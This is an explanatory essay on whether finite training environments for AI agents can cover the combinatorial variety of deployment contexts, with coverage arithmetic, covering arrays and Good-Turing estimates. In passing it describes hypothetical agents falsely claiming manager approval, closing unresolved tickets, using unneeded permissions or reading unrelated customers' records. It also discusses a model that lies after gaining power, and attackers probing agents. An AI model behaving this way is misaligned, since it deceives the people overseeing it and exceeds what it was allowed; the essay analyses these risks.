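# Finite training environments and the combinatorial growth of AI agents' deployment contexts

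## What is the argument that training environments cannot keep up with deployment?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a database search or a code editor, and reading the results. Developers train agents in environments, which are practice settings with tools, a starting state, tasks and a check that scores the outcome. They can build only a limited number of these, while users bring their own tools, files, habits and goals, in combinations that nobody listed beforehand. Some researchers conclude that training does not determine how an agent behaves in much of its real use. Others reply that an agent does not need to be trained on every combination if it has learned the parts of tasks and how they fit together.

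### How an agent learns in an environment

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stores nothing between calls. The software around it, called the harness, turns it into an agent. According to NVIDIA's developer documentation, the harness calls the model repeatedly, routes its tool requests, manages the text given to the model and determines when the task is over.

Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe the basic cycle. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program uses the scored attempts to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks a single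 attempt into steps. The agent receives an instruction and acts. Each action changes the state of the environment, which sends back an observation, and the agent acts again. After some number of turns, the environment returns a reward between 0 and 1 and is then reset to its starting state for the next attempt.

Training searches for model weights θ that maximize the expected reward J(θ) = E[r(τ)], where τ is a whole attempt and r(τ) is its reward. The average is over attempts that the agent makes in its training environments. Contexts outside those environments do not enter the formula, and the dispute is about what follows from that.

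*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of an office environment, which simulates the customer support desk of a fictional online shop for computer parts. The agent has 23 tools. Some look things up (searchOrders, searchProducts), some change records (processReturn, updateTicketStatus), and one, validateBuildCompatibility, tests whether a set of components will work together. The state consists of more than 2,500 linked records, including customers, orders, support tickets, stock levels and warranty terms. In a typical task, the agent determines whether a customer qualifies for a refund, which depends on the purchase date, the return window and the condition of the product. The checker is another language model, which compares the agent's final answer with a list of criteria that experts wrote for that task. The reward is the share of criteria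 that the answer meets, so meeting four out of five earns 0.8.

For each task, the agent makes 16 attempts, each in its own copy of the shop. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely in future and those with below-average rewards less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Suppose an agent reads the records of several unrelated customers on its way to a correct refund decision. Unless a criterion penalizes this, the attempt earns the full reward, and training gives the agent no reason to stop doing it.

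Coding environments have the same structure. In *SWE-World*, a 2026 paper on training software agents, each task comes with a code repository, a saved version of the code to start from, a problem statement such as a bug report, and a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. The reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise.

### Suites, contexts and combinations

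An environment suite is the finite set of environments that developers use to train one model. *AgentMercury*, a 2026 paper on generating business environments, describes a large one, with 43,300 tasks set in 4,326 synthetic companies. The suite has 842 tools, and each company offers between 10 and 26 of them. One training run of 200 steps covered 3,200 of the tasks, or 7.4 percent.

A deployment context is the full situation in which somebody uses an agent: its tools, the user, the data, the length of the task and the goals. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts everything external to the agent as its environment, including what users and other agents do. On that view, the context includes both a spreadsheet program and a colleague's half-finished edit to a shared spreadsheet.

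A factor is one dimension along which contexts vary. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) distinguishes changes in user requests, available tools, tool outputs and subject domain. The same paper points out that such changes cascade for an agent, because misreading a request at the start affects later steps. The starting state is also a factor. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a mock mail program that can open with an empty inbox, a project deadline with unanswered threads, or a large backlog. The possible tasks differ between these states even though the program's code is the same.

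A part is a reusable element of a task, such as a tool, skill or subtask. Looking up an order is one part, and checking whether a date falls inside a return window is another. A combination is a set of parts or factor values that occur together.

Coverage is the share of deployment that the suite has sampled, and it can be measured by count or by frequency. If the suite contains one of 1,000 possible combinations, but that combination accounts for half of all use, coverage is 0.1 percent by count and 50 percent by frequency.

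Generalization means correct behaviour in cases that training did not include, and compositional generalization means correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that training did include. Some new cases are further from the training examples than others. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post of January 2026, illustrates this with a network that learns to recognize forks. If the training pictures show forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but falls between the training examples. A six-tined fork is ordinary except for its number of tines, which is outside the training range. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below against the light, differs from the training pictures in several ways at once.

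### The argument

With these terms the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Deployment contexts are combinations of factors.
2. The number of possible combinations multiplies as factors are added.
3. Environment suites grow far more slowly than that number.
4. Training does not settle how an agent behaves in contexts that it has not sampled.
5. Deployed agents therefore often act in contexts where their behaviour is unsettled.

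In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the first premise with an everyday example. A biologist at a dinner described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel objected that the task was specific to one laboratory and its way of preparing slides, and that a working day includes about a hundred such tasks, which vary from person to person and from day to day.

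The second premise follows from arithmetic, because six factors with ten values each give a million combinations. The third rests mostly on cost. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a typical task. They cite about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and one interviewee mentioned figures around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that hand-built simulations take a lot of resources and cover a limited range of scenarios. Software that writes environments makes each one much cheaper and can vary several factors at once. But a training run still samples a finite number of these environments, and each additional factor with ten values multiplies the possible contexts by ten.

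Few people on either side would dispute the first three premises. But those premises don't fully support the word "often" in the conclusion. A vast number of unsampled contexts matters little if users almost never bring them, and we can't learn how often users do by counting combinations. The main disagreement is over the fourth premise.

### Why training might leave behaviour unsettled

A model's behaviour in a context is unsettled when more than one way of acting there fits everything that training rewarded, though the model will still do something. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on a surface that only ever holds mugs and ingredients. In deployment, the robot finds a vase there, and the training data don't determine whether breaking it is good, bad or neutral. The developers could add vases to the training set,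 but Plaut doubts that they could do the same for every object and situation, and regards some mismatch between training and deployment as inevitable.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes the point mathematically with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, whose outcomes also depend on the patient's blood pressure. In training, treatment A works for 40 percent of patients and treatment B for 60 percent, and the AI learns these effects exactly. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the better of two levels, which only 40 percent of the training patients had. The paper gives two causal models of the disease that both reproduce every observation from training. For the new patients, the first model implies that B works for 80 percent and A for 20 percent, while the second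 implies that A works for 80 percent and B for 40 percent. An AI that had learned the first model would therefore prescribe B and one that had learned the second would prescribe A, though the two were indistinguishable in training.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can rule out some decisions in the new setting, under a condition that is easier to meet when that setting was common in training. They conclude that behaviour in training partially determines behaviour elsewhere. Their theorem assumes a competent agent that picks the best action according to its own model of the world, and an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour. An observer who also knew the agent's model could predict much more.

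The philosopher Marcus Arvan defends a far stronger conclusion in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an early 2025 opinion essay in Scientific American. He argues that safety tests can never establish that a language model has the right goals, because people can put it into an unlimited number of situations and any evidence about it comes from a tiny subset of them. For example, a model could follow the rule "tell humans the truth", or a rule to tell the truth until a set moment after it gains power and then lie. All data from before that moment would fit both rules.

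This point is too general to help the combinatorial argument much. The difficulty would remain even if a suite contained every combination of tools, users and codebases, because a rule with a hidden switching date would still fit it. Two rules can also fit the same data without being equally likely to result from training, and the practical question is which compatible rules a real training process tends to produce. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related but more modest point that a difference between training and deployment does not by itself establish failure, since its significance depends on which features changed and how robust the system is.

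### The counter-claim

The opposing view accepts that training suites sample very few of the possible contexts, but holds that training can still settle how an agent behaves in the rest. An agent that can search orders, read a returns policy and compare dates has the skills to handle a refund at a shop it has never encountered, even if the policy is also new to it. On this view, the number of possible combinations is not an obstacle if training has taught the agent the individual skills and how to combine them.

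Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took this position in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked why companies build environments to teach models to use particular programs if the models can learn on the job. Amodei answered that the aim was never to teach every skill, just as nobody tries to show a model every possible arrangement of words when training it on text. He compared this to OpenAI's early language models, where GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other kinds of text, whereas GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and began to generalize. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as the range of tasks widens. Some builders of environments seem to make a similar assumption. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the tasks in a suite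 should resemble each other and draw on common skills.

Amodei's reply is an analogy and a forecast, and it leaves the mechanism uncertain. An agent could earn high rewards by learning separate parts, or by learning whole routines that happen to work in the training environments, and the two would look the same there. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, offer a neutral way to state the disagreement. They assume a large population of requirements, each with its own measure of loss, distribution of cases and threshold for acceptable loss. Training includes a sample of these requirements. For any set of requirements, let R be the average squared amount by which the agent's loss exceeds the threshold, counting zero wherever the agent stays within it. The gap is G = R(population) − R(training). A large positive G means that success in training overstates success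 across the population. In these terms, the fourth premise is that nothing in training keeps G small, and the counter-claim is that mastery of the parts does. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when learning will extend to requirements that the agent has not encountered in training.

### Competence and conduct

In a new context, both an agent's competence and its conduct can be in doubt. Competence is whether it completes the task, and conduct is whether it acts honestly and within its permitted limits. An agent in an unfamiliar shop might fail to find a customer's order, which is a failure of competence. Or it might find the order and use its tools correctly, but grant a refund that the policy forbids and falsely report that a manager approved it, which is a failure of conduct.

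Patel's macrophage example and Amodei's reply are mainly about competence, but other authors discuss conduct. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the name "Training-Situation-generalization" to the assumption that desirable behaviour reinforced in training carries over to relevant real-world situations. In the talk *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, Alan Chan doubts that such behaviour will always carry over, because agents on long tasks may deal with many different things that developers cannot predict.

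The counter-claim that training transfers to new contexts could hold for an agent's skills but not for the limits on its conduct. A skill such as searching a database tends to produce a visible result that a checker can score. But a correct answer doesn't show whether the agent obeyed a limit such as "do not open records that the task does not require", so a suite may reward the skill thousands of times and rarely or never test the limit. If only the skill then transfers, the agent will be capable in new contexts but not trustworthy. This is worse than if neither had transferred, because the agent would then get less done.

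*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formally describes the case that makes this dispute matter for risk. The case involves an intended goal and a proxy goal, which is a different goal that recommends the same actions in most situations. The two goals recommend different actions in a share α of training situations and a larger share β of deployment situations. For a support agent, the intended goal might be to resolve complaints under the shop's policy, and the proxy might be to close tickets. If both goals recommend the same actions in every training task, α is zero, and an agent that pursues the proxy earns the same rewards as one that pursues the intended goal.

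Suppose the two goals diverge in one deployed task out of a thousand, and customers give the agent a million tasks a day. The agent would then have a thousand chances a day to pursue a goal that nobody gave it, for instance by marking unresolved complaints as resolved or using permissions it does not need. Developers who tested it on new tasks from the same suite would have seen no sign of this.

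## How quickly do combinations outgrow a training suite, and does the count matter?

The second premise, that combinations multiply as factors are added, takes only arithmetic to check. Suppose a coding assistant can work with 200 tools and each user connects five of them. There are 200 choices for the first tool, 199 for the second, and so on. The order in which somebody connects the tools makes no difference, and five tools have 5! = 120 possible orders, so the number of different sets is

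C(200, 5) = (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) / 120 = 2,535,650,040.

With 20 types of user, 1,000 codebases and 4 task lengths, each set of tools can occur in 20 × 1,000 × 4 = 80,000 settings. Multiplying by the number of possible tool sets gives about 2 × 10^14 contexts.

Suppose the developer has 2,000 environments, each in a different context, and builds 2,000 more. The share of contexts covered rises from about one in 100 billion to one in 50 billion. The developer would have to double the original suite 37 times to include every context once. If users then start to connect six tools instead of five, the total number of contexts grows by a factor of 32.5, which offsets five of those doublings.

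### Longer tasks and simultaneous goals

The horizon, meaning the number of dependent steps in a task, has an even stronger effect. An agent with b choices at each step has b^T possible histories after T steps. The support agent in Mehta and colleagues' simulated shop has 23 tools. Even if we ignore what it types into them, there are 23^10, or about 4 × 10^13, possible sequences of ten calls. Doubling the length to twenty calls squares that number, giving about 1.7 × 10^27.

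Simultaneous goals add more variety, because an agent can switch between them. If three goals have ten steps each, and the steps within each goal have a fixed order, the agent can interleave them in 30!/(10!)³, or about 5.6 × 10^12, orders. The first goal's steps can occupy any 10 of the 30 positions, which allows C(30, 10) = 30,045,015 choices. The second goal's steps can occupy any 10 of the remaining 20, which allows 184,756, and the third goal's steps fill the rest. Two such goals would have only 184,756 possible orders.

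Totals like these are too high because some combinations are impossible and others are equivalent. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a laptop system with eight setup steps, such as starting the computer, opening an application and connecting devices. The steps have 40,320 possible orders, of which only around 7,000 are both valid and meaningfully different. But even if only one in a million of the coding assistant's contexts could occur, 200 million would remain.

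### Small coverage and successful learning

Machine learning often works even when the training data cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) uses the example of greyscale pictures with a million pixels, each taking one of 256 shades. There are 256^1,000,000 such pictures, a number with more than two million digits. Any collection of training photographs covers practically none of them, yet neural networks learn to tell cats from dogs. The number of possible combinations is therefore not enough, on its own, to show that training leaves an agent's behaviour in new contexts unsettled.

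High coverage does not guarantee success either. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) gives the example of pictures with nine pixels, each black or white. There are 512 such pictures and about 10^154 ways to sort them into two classes. Averaged over all those ways, every learning method does equally well on pictures it has not seen. A learner could be shown the classes of 511 pictures and still have no basis for classifying the last one, because two sortings would fit what it had seen, one for each answer. Learning works in practice because the sortings people care about have some structure.

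Lin and colleagues trace much of that structure to the small number of variables that interact at once. The formulas of physics typically multiply no more than two to four variables in any term. Their example is a microphone that records air pressure at n successive moments. If every pair of readings can interact, a description needs (n+1)(n+2)/2 numbers, or about half a million for 1,000 readings. If only neighbouring readings interact, it needs 2n, or 2,000. If the same relation also holds at every moment, it needs three.

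This explanation has limits. Lin and colleagues point out that a simple process can look very complicated to an observer who sees only some of its variables. They also study whether a small network can represent a function, which is a separate question from whether training will find it. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) emphasizes the second point and adds that many features of human vision depend on higher-order statistics, meaning patterns across many variables at once. Image classifiers are also usually tested on pictures from the same source as their training pictures, but an agent's users may bring contexts that the suite's builders rarely or never sampled.

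For an agent, the important number is how many factors jointly determine the right behaviour. The refund decision in the simulated shop depends on three. If the other connected tools and the length of the conversation don't change the right decision, contexts that differ only in those respects pose the same problem. Suppose there are n factors with v values each. If all of them matter jointly, there are v^n cases to settle. If at most t matter at once, there are C(n, t) × v^t combinations of values to learn about. With ten factors of ten values each, that is 10^10 cases if all ten matter jointly and 4,500 combinations if at most two do.

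### Covering every pair or triple

Software testers measure the t-way coverage of a set of tests, which is the proportion of all combinations of t factor values that appear in at least one test. A covering array is a set of tests with 100 percent t-way coverage, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) calls it the most commonly used type of combinatorial test suite.

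Three on-off switches have eight possible settings, but four tests cover every pair of switches: off-off-off, off-on-on, on-off-on and on-on-off. For any two switches, all four of their joint settings appear. Fewer tests are needed because each one covers three pairs at once, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of switches. For 34 switches, Kuhn and colleagues report that 33 tests cover all triples, compared with 1.7 × 10^10 tests for all settings.

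For n factors with v values each, the number of tests in a covering array that includes every t-way combination of values grows in proportion to v^t log n. Adding factors therefore adds few tests, while raising t by one multiplies the number of tests by roughly v. In the NIST guide, 172 tests cover all pairs for 10 factors of 10 values, and 229 cover all pairs for 25 such factors, although the number of possible combinations rises from 10^10 to 10^25.

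Environment builders rarely design a suite as a covering array, but random sampling also covers pairs and triples fairly quickly. Ten factors form C(10, 2) = 45 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 = 100 joint values, which makes 4,500 combinations. If every value is equally likely, a random sample contains a particular one of these with probability 1/100. The chance that N samples all miss it is 0.99^N, so the expected number of unseen pairs is 4,500 × 0.99^N. This falls below one when

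N > ln(4,500) / −ln(0.99) ≈ 837.

For triples, there are C(10, 3) × 10³ = 120,000 combinations, each with probability 1/1,000. The expected number unseen is 120,000 × 0.999^N, which falls below one when

N > ln(120,000) / −ln(0.999) ≈ 11,690.

Kuhn and colleagues report figures close to these, with 808 random tests to cover every pair and 11,690 to cover every triple. Their designed arrays need 172 and 2,367 tests. When the expected number of missing pairs is just below one, there is still a fair chance that some pair is missing. About 1,300 random samples would reduce that chance to 1 percent.

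The same formula shows what the doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 environments achieves when ten factors have ten equally likely values:

| Factors that matter jointly | Combinations of values | Share seen in 2,000 environments | Share seen in 4,000 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,500 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 120,000 | 86.5% | 98.2% |
| 4 | 2,100,000 | 18.1% | 33.0% |
| 5 | 25,200,000 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
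| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 0.00002% | 0.00004% |

So the same suite is nearly complete if behaviour depends on pairs of factors and almost empty if it depends on all ten.

Some factors have far more than ten values, however. The coding assistant has 1,000 codebases and 200 tools, which form 200,000 codebase-tool pairs. An environment with one codebase and five tools covers five of those pairs, so 2,000 such environments cover at most 5 percent of them and 4,000 cover at most 10 percent. Testers handle such factors by grouping values they expect to behave alike. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) likewise notes that continuous factors need a finite set of values before the method applies. A developer might group codebases by programming language and size. The usefulness of the coverage figure then depends on whether those groups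 capture the differences that affect the agent's behavior.

### How many factors interact in software faults

Counting combinations doesn't show how large t is in practice, but records of software failures give some evidence for ordinary programs. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, a microwave oven failure that happens only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes would count as two conditions.

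They compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The NIST guide later added data on network security software. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures that each number of conditions was enough to trigger:

| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
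| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. Testing only pairs of conditions would have missed 3 percent of the failures in medical devices but 38 percent of those in network security software. None of these failures needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* now cites thousands of failure reports in which all or nearly all failures involved at most six variables.

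These records probably over-represent simple faults. A failure that needs nine conditions would rarely occur, and an engineer who met it might not work out its cause. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls came with enough information to count the conditions. But Kuhn and colleagues made conservative assumptions about unclear browser and server reports, so some failures they counted as needing many conditions may have needed fewer.

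### Learned agents

The pattern may arise because programmers write short conditions. The NIST guide counts the variables in 7,685 branching statements (points where a program chooses what to do next) from aircraft software. About 74 percent contain a single variable and 99 percent contain four or fewer. A neural network has no such handwritten decisions, and NIST's *Autonomous Systems* explains that its behaviour depends on connections formed from large volumes of input. The page calls testing such systems "an unsolved problem", but still recommends covering combinations of five to seven factors. Its example of a rare failure, a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, involved four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

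There is some evidence of low-order structure in learned models. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) altered the inputs to image and text classifiers in several ways at once, for example by blurring a picture and changing its brightness. They measured accuracy under one or two alterations and trained a second model to predict accuracy under three or four. Across five tasks, the predictions' aggregate error was below 7 percent. Measuring single alterations would not have been enough, since a lane detector may work in fog and with motion blur but fail when both are present. A low aggregate error can hide a few combinations with very bad results. The study also tested classifiers that gave one answer per input, not agents that acted over many steps.

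Language models show a related pattern within a single input. *ProxySPEX* (2025) masks parts of a text, measures how the model's output changes, and finds that when many parts interact, smaller subsets of them often interact too. That would make complex dependences easier to find by starting from simpler ones. But the finding concerns how models respond to text, and doesn't show how many factors determine the right action in a deployment.

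Coverage also guarantees less in training than in testing. A test that triggers a fault reveals it, but a training example helps only if the agent draws the right general rule from it. The four switch tests above cover every pair, but all four have an even number of switches on. If the right action changes when the number is odd, an agent could not learn this from those examples alone. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a finding that data sets with greater coverage produced better models, which suggests that coverage helps but does not establish what a learner will infer from the data.

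Long histories are another reason for caution. Kuhn and colleagues limited their 2004 conclusion to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events, and they mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, which failed after such a sequence. Testers can extend the method to sequences by using a sequence covering array, which the NIST guide defines as a set of tests in which any t events occur in every possible order, possibly with other events between them. For 30 events, 26 tests cover all orders of any three and 166 cover all orders of any four. The 5.6 × 10^12 ways to interleave three goals would therefore matter little if the right action depended only on the order of a few steps. But these arrays assume a fixed list of events, each happening once. An agent may repeat a step, and its earlier actions determine which situations it meets later, so a developer cannot simply assign it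 a history the way a tester assigns an order for plugging in devices.

Adversarial users also weaken the reassurance. If an agent misbehaves only under one particular combination of seven factors, each with ten equally likely values, ordinary use would produce that combination about once in ten million tasks. An attacker can vary the factors and keep trying, and may also introduce one that the developers never listed, such as an odd phrasing. Arif and colleagues note that subtle changes to prompts have already led chatbots to produce harmful responses. In conventional software, attackers have seldom needed complicated combinations. Of 3,045 reported vulnerabilities that allowed someone to shut down a service, 93 percent involved a single variable and none involved more than three. But those figures cover only weaknesses that people found and reported, so they are little help in estimating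 how many factors an attacker would have to combine to mislead an agent that has already passed tests of every pair and triple.

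## How much of real use lies in rare contexts?

How much the unsampled contexts matter depends on how often users bring them, which a count of combinations doesn't measure. In many kinds of data, a few cases are very common and many are rare. When people list words that begin with a given letter, for example, some words recur often, while many others appear only once or twice. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) describes this pattern with Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the k-th most common item is proportional to k^-a. With a = 1, the tenth most common item is a tenth as frequent as the most common, and with a = 2, a hundredth. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its rare cases together make up a substantial share of the total, and a lower a makes the tail heavier.

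Combining parts can by itself produce a heavy tail. In *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025), "words" are random strings of letters that end wherever a space falls, and their frequencies still follow an approximate power law. The same reasoning applies to tool calls. Suppose an agent picks each call at random from 23 tools and has a 20 percent chance of stopping after each one. Adding one call to a sequence multiplies the number of possible sequences by 23 and divides the frequency of each by 23/0.8 = 28.75. The power-law exponent is therefore ln 28.75 / ln 23, or about 1.07, which means a very heavy tail. Real agents don't choose tools at random, and the more they favour a few tools, the lighter the tail becomes.

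### Estimating what a sample has missed

The unseen mass is the probability that the next case is of a kind not in the sample. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the study of this quantity to Alan Turing and Irving Good, who worked at the British codebreaking centre Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their estimate, known as Good-Turing, is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size.

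Suppose a shop logs 20 support sessions. Eight are about refunds, five about late orders and three about address changes. The other four are a warranty claim, a duplicate charge, a customs form and a request to merge two accounts. Each of these four kinds appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next session is of a new kind is 4/20, or 20 percent.

This works because a session's kind is missing from the other 19 sessions only if it appeared once in the full log. That is true of four of the 20 sessions, so each of those four would have been new to someone who had seen the rest. This share is a direct but rough measure of how often new kinds turn up.

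The method suits heavy-tailed distributions. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) reports that the method's relative error becomes small for roughly power-law distributions, but not for geometric ones, such as one where each kind is half as common as the one before. A sample from that distribution contains only one or two kinds seen once, and sometimes none, so the estimate fluctuates widely. This does little harm in practice because the unseen mass is then tiny. For power laws, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) proves that hardly any method could converge faster.

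### How slowly the unseen mass shrinks

Let the k-th commonest context have frequency p_k = C k^-a, where a is above 1 and C makes the frequencies add up to one. In n random samples, that context appears n × p_k times on average. Contexts with an expected count well above one have mostly appeared, and those with a count well below one mostly have not. The boundary K is where the expected count equals one:

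n × C × K^-a = 1, so K = (Cn)^(1/a).

The unseen mass is roughly the total frequency of everything rarer than that:

∫ C x^-a dx from K to infinity = C × K^(1−a) / (a − 1), which is proportional to n^(−(a−1)/a).

Halving the unseen mass therefore takes 2^(a/(a−1)) times as many samples. The table gives the results for four exponents. The values in the two middle columns come from the exact sum of p_k(1 − p_k)^n over all contexts.

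| Exponent a | Unseen mass after 2,000 samples | Unseen mass after 4,000 samples | Samples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8 times as many |
| 1.2 | 31% | 28% | 64 times as many |
| 1.1 | 56% | 53% | 2,048 times as many |

If the exponent a is 2, a suite of 2,000 environments drawn at random from deployment would miss very little use. If a is 1.2, the suite would miss almost a third of use, and doubling its size would reduce that share by only about three percentage points. So the combinatorial argument depends on a low exponent as well as a large number of contexts.

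### Rare in training and routine in use

A context can occur every day and still be too rare for a training suite to include. For example, five independent traits might each be present in 10 percent of sessions: the user writes in Portuguese, the codebase is over ten years old, the agent has access to a payment tool, the task runs past 100 steps, and a second goal arrives halfway through. All five coincide in 0.1^5 of sessions, or one in 100,000. A suite of 2,000 randomly sampled environments has about a 98 percent chance of containing no such case. The developer would need around 69,000 environments for a 50 percent chance of including at least one. If people run a billion sessions a day, about 10,000 of them have all five traits.

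A billion is an illustrative figure, but the point holds for large products. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed a sample of 13 million sessions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in June 2026. A combination that occurs in one in 100,000 sessions would appear about 130 times in that sample.

Sessions that contain at least one such combination are also common. Suppose there are 50 independent traits like these, enough to form about 2.1 million sets of five. Each set is present in only one session in 100,000, yet 57 percent of sessions have at least five traits and so contain at least one set. Most users would regularly encounter situations that the suite had never included. Real traits are not independent, since people who use payment tools may also tend to have older code, for instance. Correlation makes some combinations much more frequent than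 this calculation implies and others much rarer.

### Rare combinations and rare parts

In that example, the traits are common even though the combination of all five is rare. The suite of 2,000 environments contains each trait about 200 times, each pair of traits about 20 times and each set of three about twice. An agent that had learned how to handle each trait and how pairs of traits interact might do well with all five together. The counter-claim addresses this kind of rarity.

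A rare part poses a different problem from a rare combination. An agent has had no training with a tool that came out last month, and a general ability to combine parts isn't enough for it to work out what the tool does. It must rely on the tool's documentation and on the tool's resemblance to others it already knows.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted public tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. The number rose from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026, so a suite that included every tool available at the start would have contained less than 3 percent of those available at the end. Over the same period, the number of servers (packages of tools) that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578.

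These figures overstate the novelty, because many tools are variations on the same few functions. Use is also much more concentrated than supply. Software and IT tools make up 67 percent of the total, but the servers that mainly offer them account for 90 percent of downloads. Stein's download data don't measure how often agents call a tool, so a popular package may see little use. However, half of downloads are now for general-purpose tools such as web browsers, up from 41 percent. A browser counts as one part, but it gives the agent access to any number of unfamiliar websites.

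*Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) adapts Good-Turing to sessions that each contain several features. It estimates the number of new features in the next session by dividing the number of features seen in exactly one session by the number of sessions. If 300 tools each appear in just one of 10,000 sessions, the next 100 sessions should contain about three uses of tools absent from the first 10,000. The paper proves that this estimate is reliable when feature frequencies are heavy-tailed, and that no estimate is reliable without some assumption about those frequencies.

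### When Good-Turing gives the wrong answer

All these estimates assume that the next case comes from the same source as the sample. A training suite usually violates this assumption because its builders choose what goes into it. Suppose they write 20 environments for each of 100 kinds of task. No kind appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass is zero, even if users mostly want something else. If they write 2,000 environments, each of a different kind, the estimate is 100 percent. Both estimates depend only on how the builders chose the environments.

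The tasks in coding-agent benchmarks can differ greatly from those in real use. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared real coding sessions from June and July 2026 with 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, a widely used set of tests based on problems in software projects. Bug fixing accounted for 67.4 percent of the benchmark tasks but only 13.8 percent of the real sessions that had a task label. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) found many requests to explain code, plan, review and run things in a sample of sessions from JetBrains programming tools. By contrast, almost 94 percent of tasks in the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro ask for a new feature or a bug fix.

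Building tasks from real sessions doesn't fully solve this. *SWE-Together* (2026) started with 11,260 real coding sessions and turned 109 of them, or 0.97 percent, into tasks that an agent can run and a program can check. Shi and colleagues excluded requests that depended on missing private files or on services they could not reproduce. These tasks are for testing, but training environments also need a reproducible starting state and a way to score the result. Contexts that lack either are likely to be missing from suites, even if they are common in real use.

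A developer who has deployment logs can do better by drawing sessions from them at random and checking what share are of kinds missing from the suite. But this measures only past use, which may differ from future use. According to Anthropic (2026), conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. A log covering a full year would include that cycle, but it would not show later changes in who the users are. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of OpenAI's agent Codex increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers. Over the same period, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold.

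### What usage data show

The broadest figures come from Anthropic (2026), which sorted conversations with its model Claude from November 2025 by type of work task, using O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations. Conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, covered more than 3,000 tasks. The most common task, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6 percent of use, and the top ten made up 24 percent. Among business customers who connect to Claude through their own software, the top ten made up 32 percent. Anthropic found that use of Claude.ai had become more diverse by February 2026, and the news site The Decoder put the top ten's share at 19 percent.

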